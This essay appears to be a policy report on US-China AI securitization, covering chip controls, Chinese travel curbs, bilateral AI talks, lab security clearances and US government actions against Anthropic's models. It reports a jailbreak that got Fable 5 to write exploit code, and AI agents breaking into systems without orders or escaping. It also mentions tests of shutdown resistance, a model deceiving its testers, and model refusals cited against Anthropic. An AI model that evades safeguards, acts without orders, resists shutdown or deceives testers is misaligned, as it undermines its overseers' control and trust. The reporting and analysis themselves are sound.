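Chinese officials' standard complaint about American technology policy is that Washington stretches national security to cover ordinary trade. They made it twice on 17 November 2026, the day after the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United States "keeps overstretching the concept of national security" and called the rule economic coercion (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). The commerce ministry made the same charge and threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). In June it had accused Washington of abusing export controls "under the pretext of national security"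 (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026).

The three statements resemble the critics' case against securitization, but they are all about chips. The commerce ministry has also protested over the distillation allegations, which concern models. In these protests, Beijing did not object to American labs guarding their buildings or vetting their staff. That proves little by itself, since a government that hoped to steal from a lab would be unlikely to complain publicly about the lab's security. Still, it fits the distinction in spiral theory between precautions that only protect and those that take something from a rival.

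### Chinese views beyond the official line

The English edition of Global Times is a state newspaper for foreign readers, so the scholars it quotes are partly delivering a message. Even so, Chinese scholars disagree about what drives American policy. Guo presented the chip rule as part of a campaign to suppress Chinese high-tech industry. Chen Hong of East China Normal University also spoke of containment, but told the newspaper that officials had issued the rule hastily, under domestic political pressure and amid power struggles between departments. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times (2026) that Trump's basic approach to China had not changed, despite his party's setbacks in the midterm elections.

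In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called Xi and Trump's November summit their friendliest of the year, but said it would not change America's decision to compete strategically with China. He said there was no need to "harbour excessive illusions".

If Chen is right, Beijing can wait for the quarrel in Washington to pass or bargain with friendlier officials, but if Zhu is right, it should build its own technology, because it can expect to lose access to American technology whatever it says.

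Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the ban on shipments of advanced chips was a problem for his company, while money never had been. He was admitting a weakness to Chinese readers, which makes him more believable than the experts in Global Times who say such restrictions won't hold back Chinese AI.

It is harder to show that Beijing reacted to American talk of a Manhattan Project for AGI. *China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley, 2025) lists that 2024 proposal among American responses to China's ambitions, which Beijing had published in a 2017 national AI plan. Chinese officials also have firmer evidence than slogans that American labs work with American security agencies. The Cairo Review notes that press reports in June 2026 suggested the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks,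 presumably for future attacks. Gentler language from Washington would not have changed how Beijing saw this.

### China's own securitization

China was treating AI as a security matter before Washington imposed its sweeping chip controls in October 2022. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Jinghan Zeng, then at Lancaster University, applied the Copenhagen School's framework to official Chinese statements. He argued that the central government was using security language to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. He traced this language to old anxieties about China's technology, the government's need to protect its hold on power, and tension with other great powers.

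Zeng argues that these claims are aimed mainly at a domestic audience. That weakens the idea that China treated AI as a security issue simply because Americans did, although Washington had already put Huawei on an export blacklist in 2019. Zeng also thought the policy's inward-looking technological nationalism might damage the industry it was supposed to strengthen.

Adam Bartley, a security researcher at RMIT University in Melbourne, explains why Beijing found its local governments hard to direct. The 2017 plan told them to build AI industries and parks, and they pursued economic growth more than the central government's goals of defence and global competition. China also aimed to make 70 percent of its own semiconductors by 2025, but estimates put the figure at about 30 percent in 2024. Beijing took more control from 2022, and in July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly criticised local officials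 for reckless investment in strategic industries.

Bartley thinks American export bans deepened this centralisation, because Beijing realised that subsidies and local initiative could not replace the chips it had lost. The explanation is plausible, but for that step he cites Zeng's article, which came out a year before the October 2022 controls. Xi's complaint about duplicated projects would also have made sense without a foreign rival.

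Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese policy has swung between control and growth since 2017 as Beijing's view of its own technology and economy has changed. If so, American measures affect Chinese policy partly by changing how strong Beijing thinks it is, but many things unrelated to Washington also shape that view.

### What each government means by "safety"

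The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese official can call for AI *anquan* without choosing between them. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) examines how American, European and Chinese policy documents from 2023 to 2025 use such words. The documents include the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

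They moved a window fifteen words wide along the texts and recorded which words appeared in it together. To measure the tie between two words, they used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x, y)

p(x) is the share of windows that contain word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both words. The score is 0 when the two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 when they always appear together. Guo and Zhang also mapped the words as a network and looked for the words with the most connections and those connected to other influential words.

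| | Most connected term | Words most closely tied to "safety" | Most influential terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | High risk | Health (0.517), security (0.319) | Conformity assessment, notified body |
| United States | Risk | Robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | Education, employment, finance |
| China | *Anquan* | Stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226) | Generated content, labelling |

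Guo and Zhang conclude that Europe treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They call this "structural incommensurability", meaning that the three governments use the same words for different things, and argue that it obstructs cooperation even when everyone sincerely wants to cooperate.

The conclusion is more reliable than the numbers behind it. Because the window moves one word at a time, each use of a word appears in fifteen windows. "Robustness" appears in just fifteen American windows, so the main American finding seems to rest on a single use of the word. The Chinese word for stability appears in 135 windows, or about nine uses. The European result has much stronger support, since "health" appears in 975 windows, 715 of which also contain "safety".

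The choice of documents matters too. Biden's order, which Trump has since revoked, was the main example of risk-based language in Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's study. A collection of American export control rules would probably have produced a very different map. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may differ from what officials do. They also claim that governments that define AI so differently cannot be competing over a single asset, but the dispute over Nvidia's chips, in which both sides know what they are competing for, suggests that they can.

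The finding about *anquan* is still useful to negotiators. When a Chinese official promises to test models for safety, an American counterpart may be thinking of bioweapons, while the official is also thinking of content that could cause unrest.

### Which restrictions came first

China has for years restricted the travel of nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state companies. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States because it feared leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. By May 2026 it had begun to require some people at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. It chose them for their importance to the country, not just their seniority, according to The Straits Times' *China expands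 travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. In September it extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). The reports of the 2026 curbs rely on anonymous sources, and neither the companies nor the industry ministry commented.

The approval rule came before Washington's June 2026 directive on the AI industry's own work, so it cannot have been a reply to it. American chip controls were already years old when the rule appeared, but they give Beijing no obvious reason to keep engineers at home. Fear of losing people and secrets is a more obvious reason. In ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales pointed to American tech companies that offer salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of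 dollars.

Meta had also agreed to buy Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore, for $2 billion. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase and reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China during its investigation. The anonymous sources said the travel curbs were not necessarily linked to Manus, but the deal intensified officials' fear of losing technology and talent. In this case, a purchase by an American company seems to have alarmed Beijing at least as much as any US government measure.

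China invokes security as broadly as it accuses Washington of doing. The Korean news report *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026) describes new Chinese exit rules that took effect in September. The State Council, China's cabinet, said their purpose was to protect sovereignty, security and development interests. In November the commerce ministry cited the same three interests when it threatened to retaliate against the American chip rule. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) relays an account that China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. Both governments may therefore worry about the same traffic, Washington because it could leak American know-how and Beijing because it could leak Chinese data.

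China has not taken over its leading labs. The Cairo Review calls Beijing's approach "state steering", which relies on cybersecurity reviews, model registration, purchasing and the allocation of computing power. With so many ways to influence companies, Beijing has less need to seize them, and a seized lab might lose its best researchers. The travel curbs also risk driving away talent, because ambitious engineers may leave early in their careers, before they are important enough to need permission.

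China has clearly adopted some measures in response to American ones. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls. It later suspended the ban, and the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026.

Beijing adopted the goal of self-sufficiency in chips in 2014, long before the main American controls, but the controls made it more urgent. Washington has since allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 processor under licence, and China has bought few of them. Trump said Beijing had mostly refused to let its companies buy the chip because "they want to develop their own". If China only wanted self-sufficiency because it couldn't buy American chips, the offer should have slowed the effort. But Beijing might also refuse the chips because it fears that Washington would cut off supplies again once Chinese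 factories depended on them. That possibility supports the critics' view that rivalry is hard to end, since lifting a restriction doesn't remove the fear that it will return.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

If securitization blocked cooperation outright, the two governments should have talked less as the controls tightened. In 2026 they talked more.

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of the technology, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

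In May 2026, Trump and Xi's summit in Beijing put a dialogue on governing frontier models on the agenda, "primarily because of Mythos", according to an essay in The Cairo Review. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the general public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. The essay is an analyst's judgement, not an official account of the summit. Still, the critics' theory would not predict the outcome it describes, in which alarm about a powerful American model helped start a conversation with China even though the model also gave American spies a better tool.

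Officials then held the first AI dialogue within the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington in late September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue that would next meet by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but made no major breakthroughs.

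The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese foreign ministry, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, announced a "China-US AI Dialogue".

On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two governments to use their next meeting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The purpose was partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

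Six days later the Commerce Department issued the chip rule. It aimed to stop Chinese companies from avoiding export controls by renting American chips in other countries, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that an overseas data centre will use its chips to provide significant computing power to a company based in China. Existing data centres got 90 days to obtain approval. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington thinks smuggling is more likely. It exempts some commercial systems, such as those that recommend products to online shoppers.

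The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the Commerce Department to write the rule, so Bessent's department was tightening controls on China while he prepared to discuss AI safety with Beijing. American officials are therefore hard to sort into those who treat AI as a national security issue and those who cooperate with China.

The summit in Shenzhen went ahead on 19 November despite the chip rule and an espionage scandal at Nvidia. China had called the spying accusations a smear. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that it "always remains under human control". China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Xi appeared to refer to the chip rule only once, and indirectly, when he said that disagreements should not escalate.

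Bessent later said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### Why the talks survived

Beijing may have reasons to talk other than shared alarm. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China urgently needed to stop a spiral of new export controls, and that Trump was Xi's best hope of doing so. She thought Chinese officials saw the latest restrictions as the work of a divided administration. By her account, the controls gave Beijing a reason to keep talking, the opposite of what the critics would predict. But a government that talks to get chips may lose interest in AI safety if it doesn't get them.

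Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump has more freedom to approve talks because he believes the United States is ahead. This partly supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead gives a country room to be cautious. So far, though, the American lead has produced talks but no slowdown.

The talks also continued because officials had placed the first AI dialogue of 2026 inside a trade process. Both governments already wanted to protect that process, since their trade truce was due for renewal in January 2027. Ending the AI talks could have endangered tariff cuts and farm purchases. But a trade dispute could also end the AI talks.

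### Talking without restraint

The critics can reply that neither government has agreed to build, train or release anything more slowly. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that minimal safeguards would be good. When reporters asked what they would be, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech iDNES.cz report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. In September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

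The understanding on military AI is similarly loose. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would check compliance, and that they have yet to decide which operations the understanding covers or how much human involvement is enough. An officer who approved a machine's recommendation after two seconds might meet its terms. Bessent said the agreement would not stop either country from seeking a technological advantage. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

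This reply is correct about the results but doesn't show that securitization caused them. The Geneva talks in 2024 produced less, even though there was less alarm and fewer controls were in place. Trump also opposes AI regulation at home and abroad on economic grounds, and China's government wants growth, so both might have refused limits even without a security rivalry. Two sets of talks under different presidents cannot separate these causes. They do show that cooperation is possible despite security measures, but such measures may still keep it shallow.

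Secrecy is a more specific obstacle. Bessent promised to exchange testing practices with China five months after Washington had set up a way to test unreleased models against classified benchmarks. American officials could still describe how they organise a test, or share methods for checking whether a model resists shutdown. They will find it much harder to discuss tests for cyberattacks or bioweapons, two of the dangers both governments have most reason to fear.

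The incident channel needs less trust, because neither government has to give up a capability. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, imagined American AI agents breaking into sensitive Chinese systems without orders, much as OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. He asked how Washington would convince Beijing that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A message sent quickly through the channel might help, particularly if it included technical details that China could check against its own records.

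The governments have not said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what kind of notice each side would have to give. Stephen Wu, who runs the Carthage Capital fund, asked whether the definition would include a stolen model, and who would answer on each side. Theft would be awkward to discuss, because the government receiving the warning might have carried it out. An escaped agent is easier to discuss, but only if the company that built it tells its own government quickly. If a lab didn't report a runaway agent, just as OpenAI didn't report its 2023 breach to the FBI, American officials would have nothing to tell Beijing before the Chinese found the agent themselves.

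## Clearances, classified work and foreign staff inside AI companies

Classification limits what people inside one company may tell each other, as well as what the US government may tell China. An American lab that takes on classified work has to separate staff who may see secrets from the rest, mainly by citizenship, and many of the people who build frontier models are foreign nationals.

### How a person gets a clearance

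A person can apply for a clearance only if a government agency, or a company that already does classified work, sponsors them for a particular job. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, employers, debts, drug use, relatives abroad and foreign friends. Investigators, usually from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, check the answers, and for the highest level they also interview people who know the candidate. An official then weighs the results against thirteen concerns, including whether a foreign government could pressure the candidate through family.

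Clearance levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much harm officials would expect from a leak. Some intelligence requires approval beyond Top Secret, and people may read it only in specially built rooms. A clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets, but they must also need the particular information for their work, a rule called need-to-know. Two colleagues with the same clearance may therefore be unable to discuss their projects with each other.

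Only American citizens can hold a clearance, but a 1995 executive order allows a narrow exception for foreigners with rare expertise that the government badly needs. They can see information only up to the Secret level, and only if the government would be willing to release it to their own country. Investigators must also be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life. A British researcher might occasionally qualify, but a Chinese researcher almost never would.

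People with clearances must report foreign travel and close or continuing relationships with foreigners. They would have to report sharing a flat with a colleague from Shanghai, but normally not just working beside them. The duty of secrecy lasts for life. Anyone who has had access to the most sensitive intelligence must also let the government review related writing before publishing it. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take former CIA officer Frank Snepp's earnings from a book he had published without this review, although the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed no classified information.

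### How a company gets one

A company needs its own clearance, called a facility clearance, before it can receive classified material. It too needs a sponsor. Its most senior managers must hold personal clearances, and it must appoint a security officer and run a programme to detect disloyal insiders.

A company seeking clearance for classified work must disclose any foreign ownership, control or influence. A foreign shareholder doesn't automatically disqualify it. If the shareholder's stake carries no right to a board seat, a formal promise by the board to keep the investor away from classified work may be enough. A foreign owner that controls the company may have to hand its voting rights to government-approved American citizens. These rules matter to Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI because all three have taken money from Gulf state funds.

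A lab can do a lot of classified work with a small cleared staff. The people who install and maintain a model on a classified network need clearances, but the researchers who trained it generally don't. Labs have therefore taken defence contracts without clearing most of their researchers.

### From contracts to a blacklist

Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 on an isolated network for American intelligence agencies in 2024. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for agencies that handle classified information. That summer the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

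Officials also began to test models in classified settings. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow such testing. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, CAISI had already run more than 40 evaluations, and the labs supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards for these tests.

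By then Anthropic was losing its military business. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials traditionally apply to hostile or compromised suppliers. He issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March.

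The designation restricts the Pentagon's use of Claude and its contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work. Hegseth relied on two laws, which Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* compares. Anthropic challenged each in a different court and won only one case.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
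| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful (August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (September 2026) |
| Status in late November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The California judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The appeals court concluded that Hegseth acted because contract talks failed, and that he didn't need to show malice.

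According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The court's majority thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after installation. The court still considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

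On 18 November the administration asked the full appeals court not to rehear the case, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote that the full court would probably rehear it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

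A military has good reason to avoid a supplier whose product might refuse an order, but the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. Hegseth instead restricted what other companies could use in their Pentagon work, under a law meant to keep saboteurs and spies out of government systems. The restriction did not make Claude harder to steal. Seventeen former security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, warned the appeals court that developers would hesitate to build in safeguards that could get them blacklisted, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Their fear is plausible, but nobody has yet measured such an effect.

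### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Anthropic offered the other version, Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations for defending their software.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export control directive that took effect immediately. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

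The directive could apply to people in California because American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, or a "deemed export". The rule ordinarily covers things like designs and source code and exempts green card holders. This time, the Commerce Department was restricting the use of a model whose weights users never receive. National Law Review described this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

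Commerce's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood from officials that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic replied that this was a narrow flaw of a kind every developer has, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt the release of new frontier models. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Anthropic added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If so, a Chinese lab could already provide anything the order kept from China. Anthropic had an obvious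 interest in playing down the flaw, but Fortune (2026) reported that a cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the research also said it wasn't geared towards attacks.

Banning foreigners was a poor response to a jailbreak, because the jailbreak would work just as well for an American criminal, whom the directive didn't cover. It also kept foreign engineers at Anthropic from using the model to help repair it. The ban would make more sense if officials feared a particular foreign user. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentioned a possible concern that a China-linked group might use the flaw to reach Mythos, but treated it as unconfirmed because it came from anonymous sources.

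*Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that on 26 June Commerce allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in the words of the department's letter. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. It also promised to report security risks and malicious use, and to work with the government on how it releases future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) that it was unclear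 what the company had changed to address the concern about foreign nationals.

The government never issued a comparable public order against OpenAI, but at the government's request, the company initially limited GPT-5.6 to customers that officials had approved. The power to stop a release can therefore influence companies even when the government has not used it against them.

The episode might also discourage labs from talking about danger. Some critics said Anthropic's own warnings had helped cause the ban. A Financial Times analysis, republished by Ars Technica as *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), found that five in every thousand words from Anthropic in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, against 0.6 for OpenAI. The count doesn't show that the warnings influenced the Commerce Department. But if other labs believe they did, they have a reason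 to publish fewer warnings, and the public would lose unclassified information.

### Who would be shut out

The leading labs don't publish a breakdown of their staff by nationality. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* cites a Newsweek count of 219 people approved to work for Anthropic on H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. The count may include people who have since left, and it omits green card holders and people on other visas, so it is a poor guide to what share of the researchers are foreign.

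Surveys of the wider field suggest that a large share of AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022, whom it treated as roughly the top fifth of the field. Of those working at American institutions, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. When Meta announced a new superintelligence team in 2025, all eleven researchers it named were immigrants, and seven had been born in China. First degrees and birthplaces are only a rough guide to citizenship, since many immigrants have naturalised and could apply for a clearance. Even so, a lab that required clearances for its most advanced work would probably have to exclude a substantial part of its research staff from that work.

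Clearance requirements would affect teams more than individuals. If, for example, 40 percent of a lab's researchers could not get clearances and teams formed at random, the chance that every member of a five-person team could get one would be 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. Real teams don't form at random, and a lab could regroup its staff, but that would separate people who had chosen to work together because of what they knew.

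Dividing staff into cleared and uncleared would be particularly awkward for safety work. If a classified test found that a model could help make a weapon, cleared managers might have to tell an uncleared engineer to change its training without saying why. The engineer might then fix the wrong thing, or fix the right thing but be unable to check that it had worked. Uncleared staff would also find it hard to object if managers released the model anyway, because they could not see the evidence. A company can create similar divisions through its own rules, as the SL5 Task Force's five tiers of staff would, but it can relax those rules in an emergency, whereas it has no authority to declassify a government test.

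There is little evidence yet that security measures are driving foreign researchers out of American labs. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment study of 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 found that 87 were still at one. But it was published before the June directive, so it can't show how researchers reacted to being cut off from their own company's model.

Anthropic told investors that its public positions might expose its staff to "targeted immigration or visa actions". Companies list many possible harms in investor filings, however, and this one did not allege that any visa action had occurred. The administration has also imposed a $100,000 charge on certain new H-1B petitions, so even a fall in foreign hiring would be hard to attribute to lab security. Past experience gives some grounds for worry. For example, many Chinese-born scientists felt singled out by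 the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage. It would help if the labs published how many job offers foreign candidates declined, and how many foreign researchers left, before and after June 2026.

### What a cleared employee may say

Holding a clearance doesn't make everything a person knows secret. Under the executive order that governs classification, officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and they may not do so to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment. A cleared researcher who saw a company's model deceive its testers in an unclassified experiment could still report it, subject to the company's confidentiality rules.

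If the evidence comes from classified work, the researcher may take it to an agency's inspector general or the intelligence committees in Congress through set procedures, but not to a journalist or a state official without a clearance. California's AI safety law, in force since January 2026, protects certain lab employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, but a state can't authorise anyone to disclose federal secrets. A researcher could therefore report a danger found in a company test to the attorney general, but might have to keep the same warning within federal channels if it came from a classified test.

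Many employees would not know exactly what they were allowed to disclose, and breaking a secrecy agreement with the government can lead to prison. In 2024 OpenAI stopped enforcing exit agreements that barred former employees from criticising the company, after journalists revealed them and staff protested, but a company can't release anyone from a secrecy agreement with the government. A former employee who wanted to write about a model's ability to design weapons might also have to wait for officials to review the text, even if every fact in it came from public sources.

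Nobody knows how many warnings this would suppress, and probably nobody ever will, because people who decide to keep quiet rarely leave a record. Labs could reduce the danger by doing safety tests in unclassified settings wherever possible and telling cleared staff in writing which of their work is classified.

### What clearances could protect

The best argument for clearances is that they let the government give a lab specific warnings. An intelligence agency might learn that foreign spies had recruited an employee or found a security flaw in a particular piece of software. Officials can sometimes share a version without the secret details, but removing them takes time and makes the warning harder to act on. If the lab's head of security holds a clearance, officials can share the full warning. The lab needs only a handful of cleared people for this, and they need not be the ones who train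 models.

Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes requiring security clearances for AI researchers to guard against insiders. Linwei Ding's theft from Google showed that this danger is real. Ding was a Chinese national, so a citizenship rule would have kept him away from classified work at Google, but it would also have excluded every other Chinese engineer there. According to prosecutors, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at an American office to make him appear to be at work while he was in China. A company can investigate that kind of deception, and detect an engineer uploading hundreds of confidential files, without the government's help.

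Clearances have not kept traitors out of the agencies that rely on them most. Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI were American citizens with high clearances, and both spied for Moscow for years. Investigators mainly look for warning signs in a candidate's past, but someone may start spying long after passing. Continuing checks of finances and travel help reduce this risk, as does a rule that nobody may handle model weights alone. Labs could apply that rule to citizens and foreigners alike.

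## What the public and allied governments can still see

Classification affects people outside the labs too. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that limits what they can learn about how the government judges a new model. Most of the order concerns protecting computer systems from hackers, but one section sets up a review of the most capable models.

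### A classified threshold

The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, designates these models after consulting other officials.

A developer may ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Ordinary users may have to wait longer, because that release is limited to those partners.

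The order rules out any compulsory licence or permit. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies that don't take part may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the promise of no licensing does not cover export controls. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used those controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

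Developers may not learn much about the tests either. Wilson Sonsini notes that the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities", sets no deadline for the government to reply, and has officials share results with developers only "as appropriate".

The order's secrecy requirements are fairly narrow. It classifies only the benchmarking process, which covers hacking but not biological weapons or loss of control. Officials later chose to hide the rest of the framework, such as how a company applies or who can be a trusted partner, although the order doesn't tell them to.

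### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the AI review framework on 1 August. According to Semafor, the White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to release the details. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House previewed the document to selected technology companies that month and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to ask for its publication, arguing that the secrecy favours the biggest labs because everyone else has to build models without knowing the rules.

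Others doubted that anyone could trust the process. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that lawmakers had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that helped lead the campaign for publication, said the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". The known cases support the group's complaint about criteria better than its claim that the administration regularly prevented releases.

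A Semafor columnist defended the confidentiality. He conceded that nobody approves drugs or tests cars by secret methods, but he thought there was not yet much to hide, because the science of AI safety is about as mature as aviation was in the 1920s. He believed the review's real purpose was to let the government learn early what new models can do in cyberattack and defence, and that it would want to keep those findings private anyway.

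The second argument is a good reason to hide test questions and results, particularly if a model has found a security flaw in a foreign network, but not to hide the application procedure from a small developer when OpenAI has already seen it. The aviation comparison supports publication, because in 1926 Congress told the Commerce Department to investigate civil air accidents and make their causes public. If the columnist is right about the purpose, a completed review is not evidence that a model is safe.

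As of 10 September, the White House had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Would-be participants also struggled to understand the arrangements. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted partner programme as among the most sought-after in corporate America. Two weeks after the CBS report, the public learned of an apparent rule about foreign access from an anonymous official.

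### The hold on British testing

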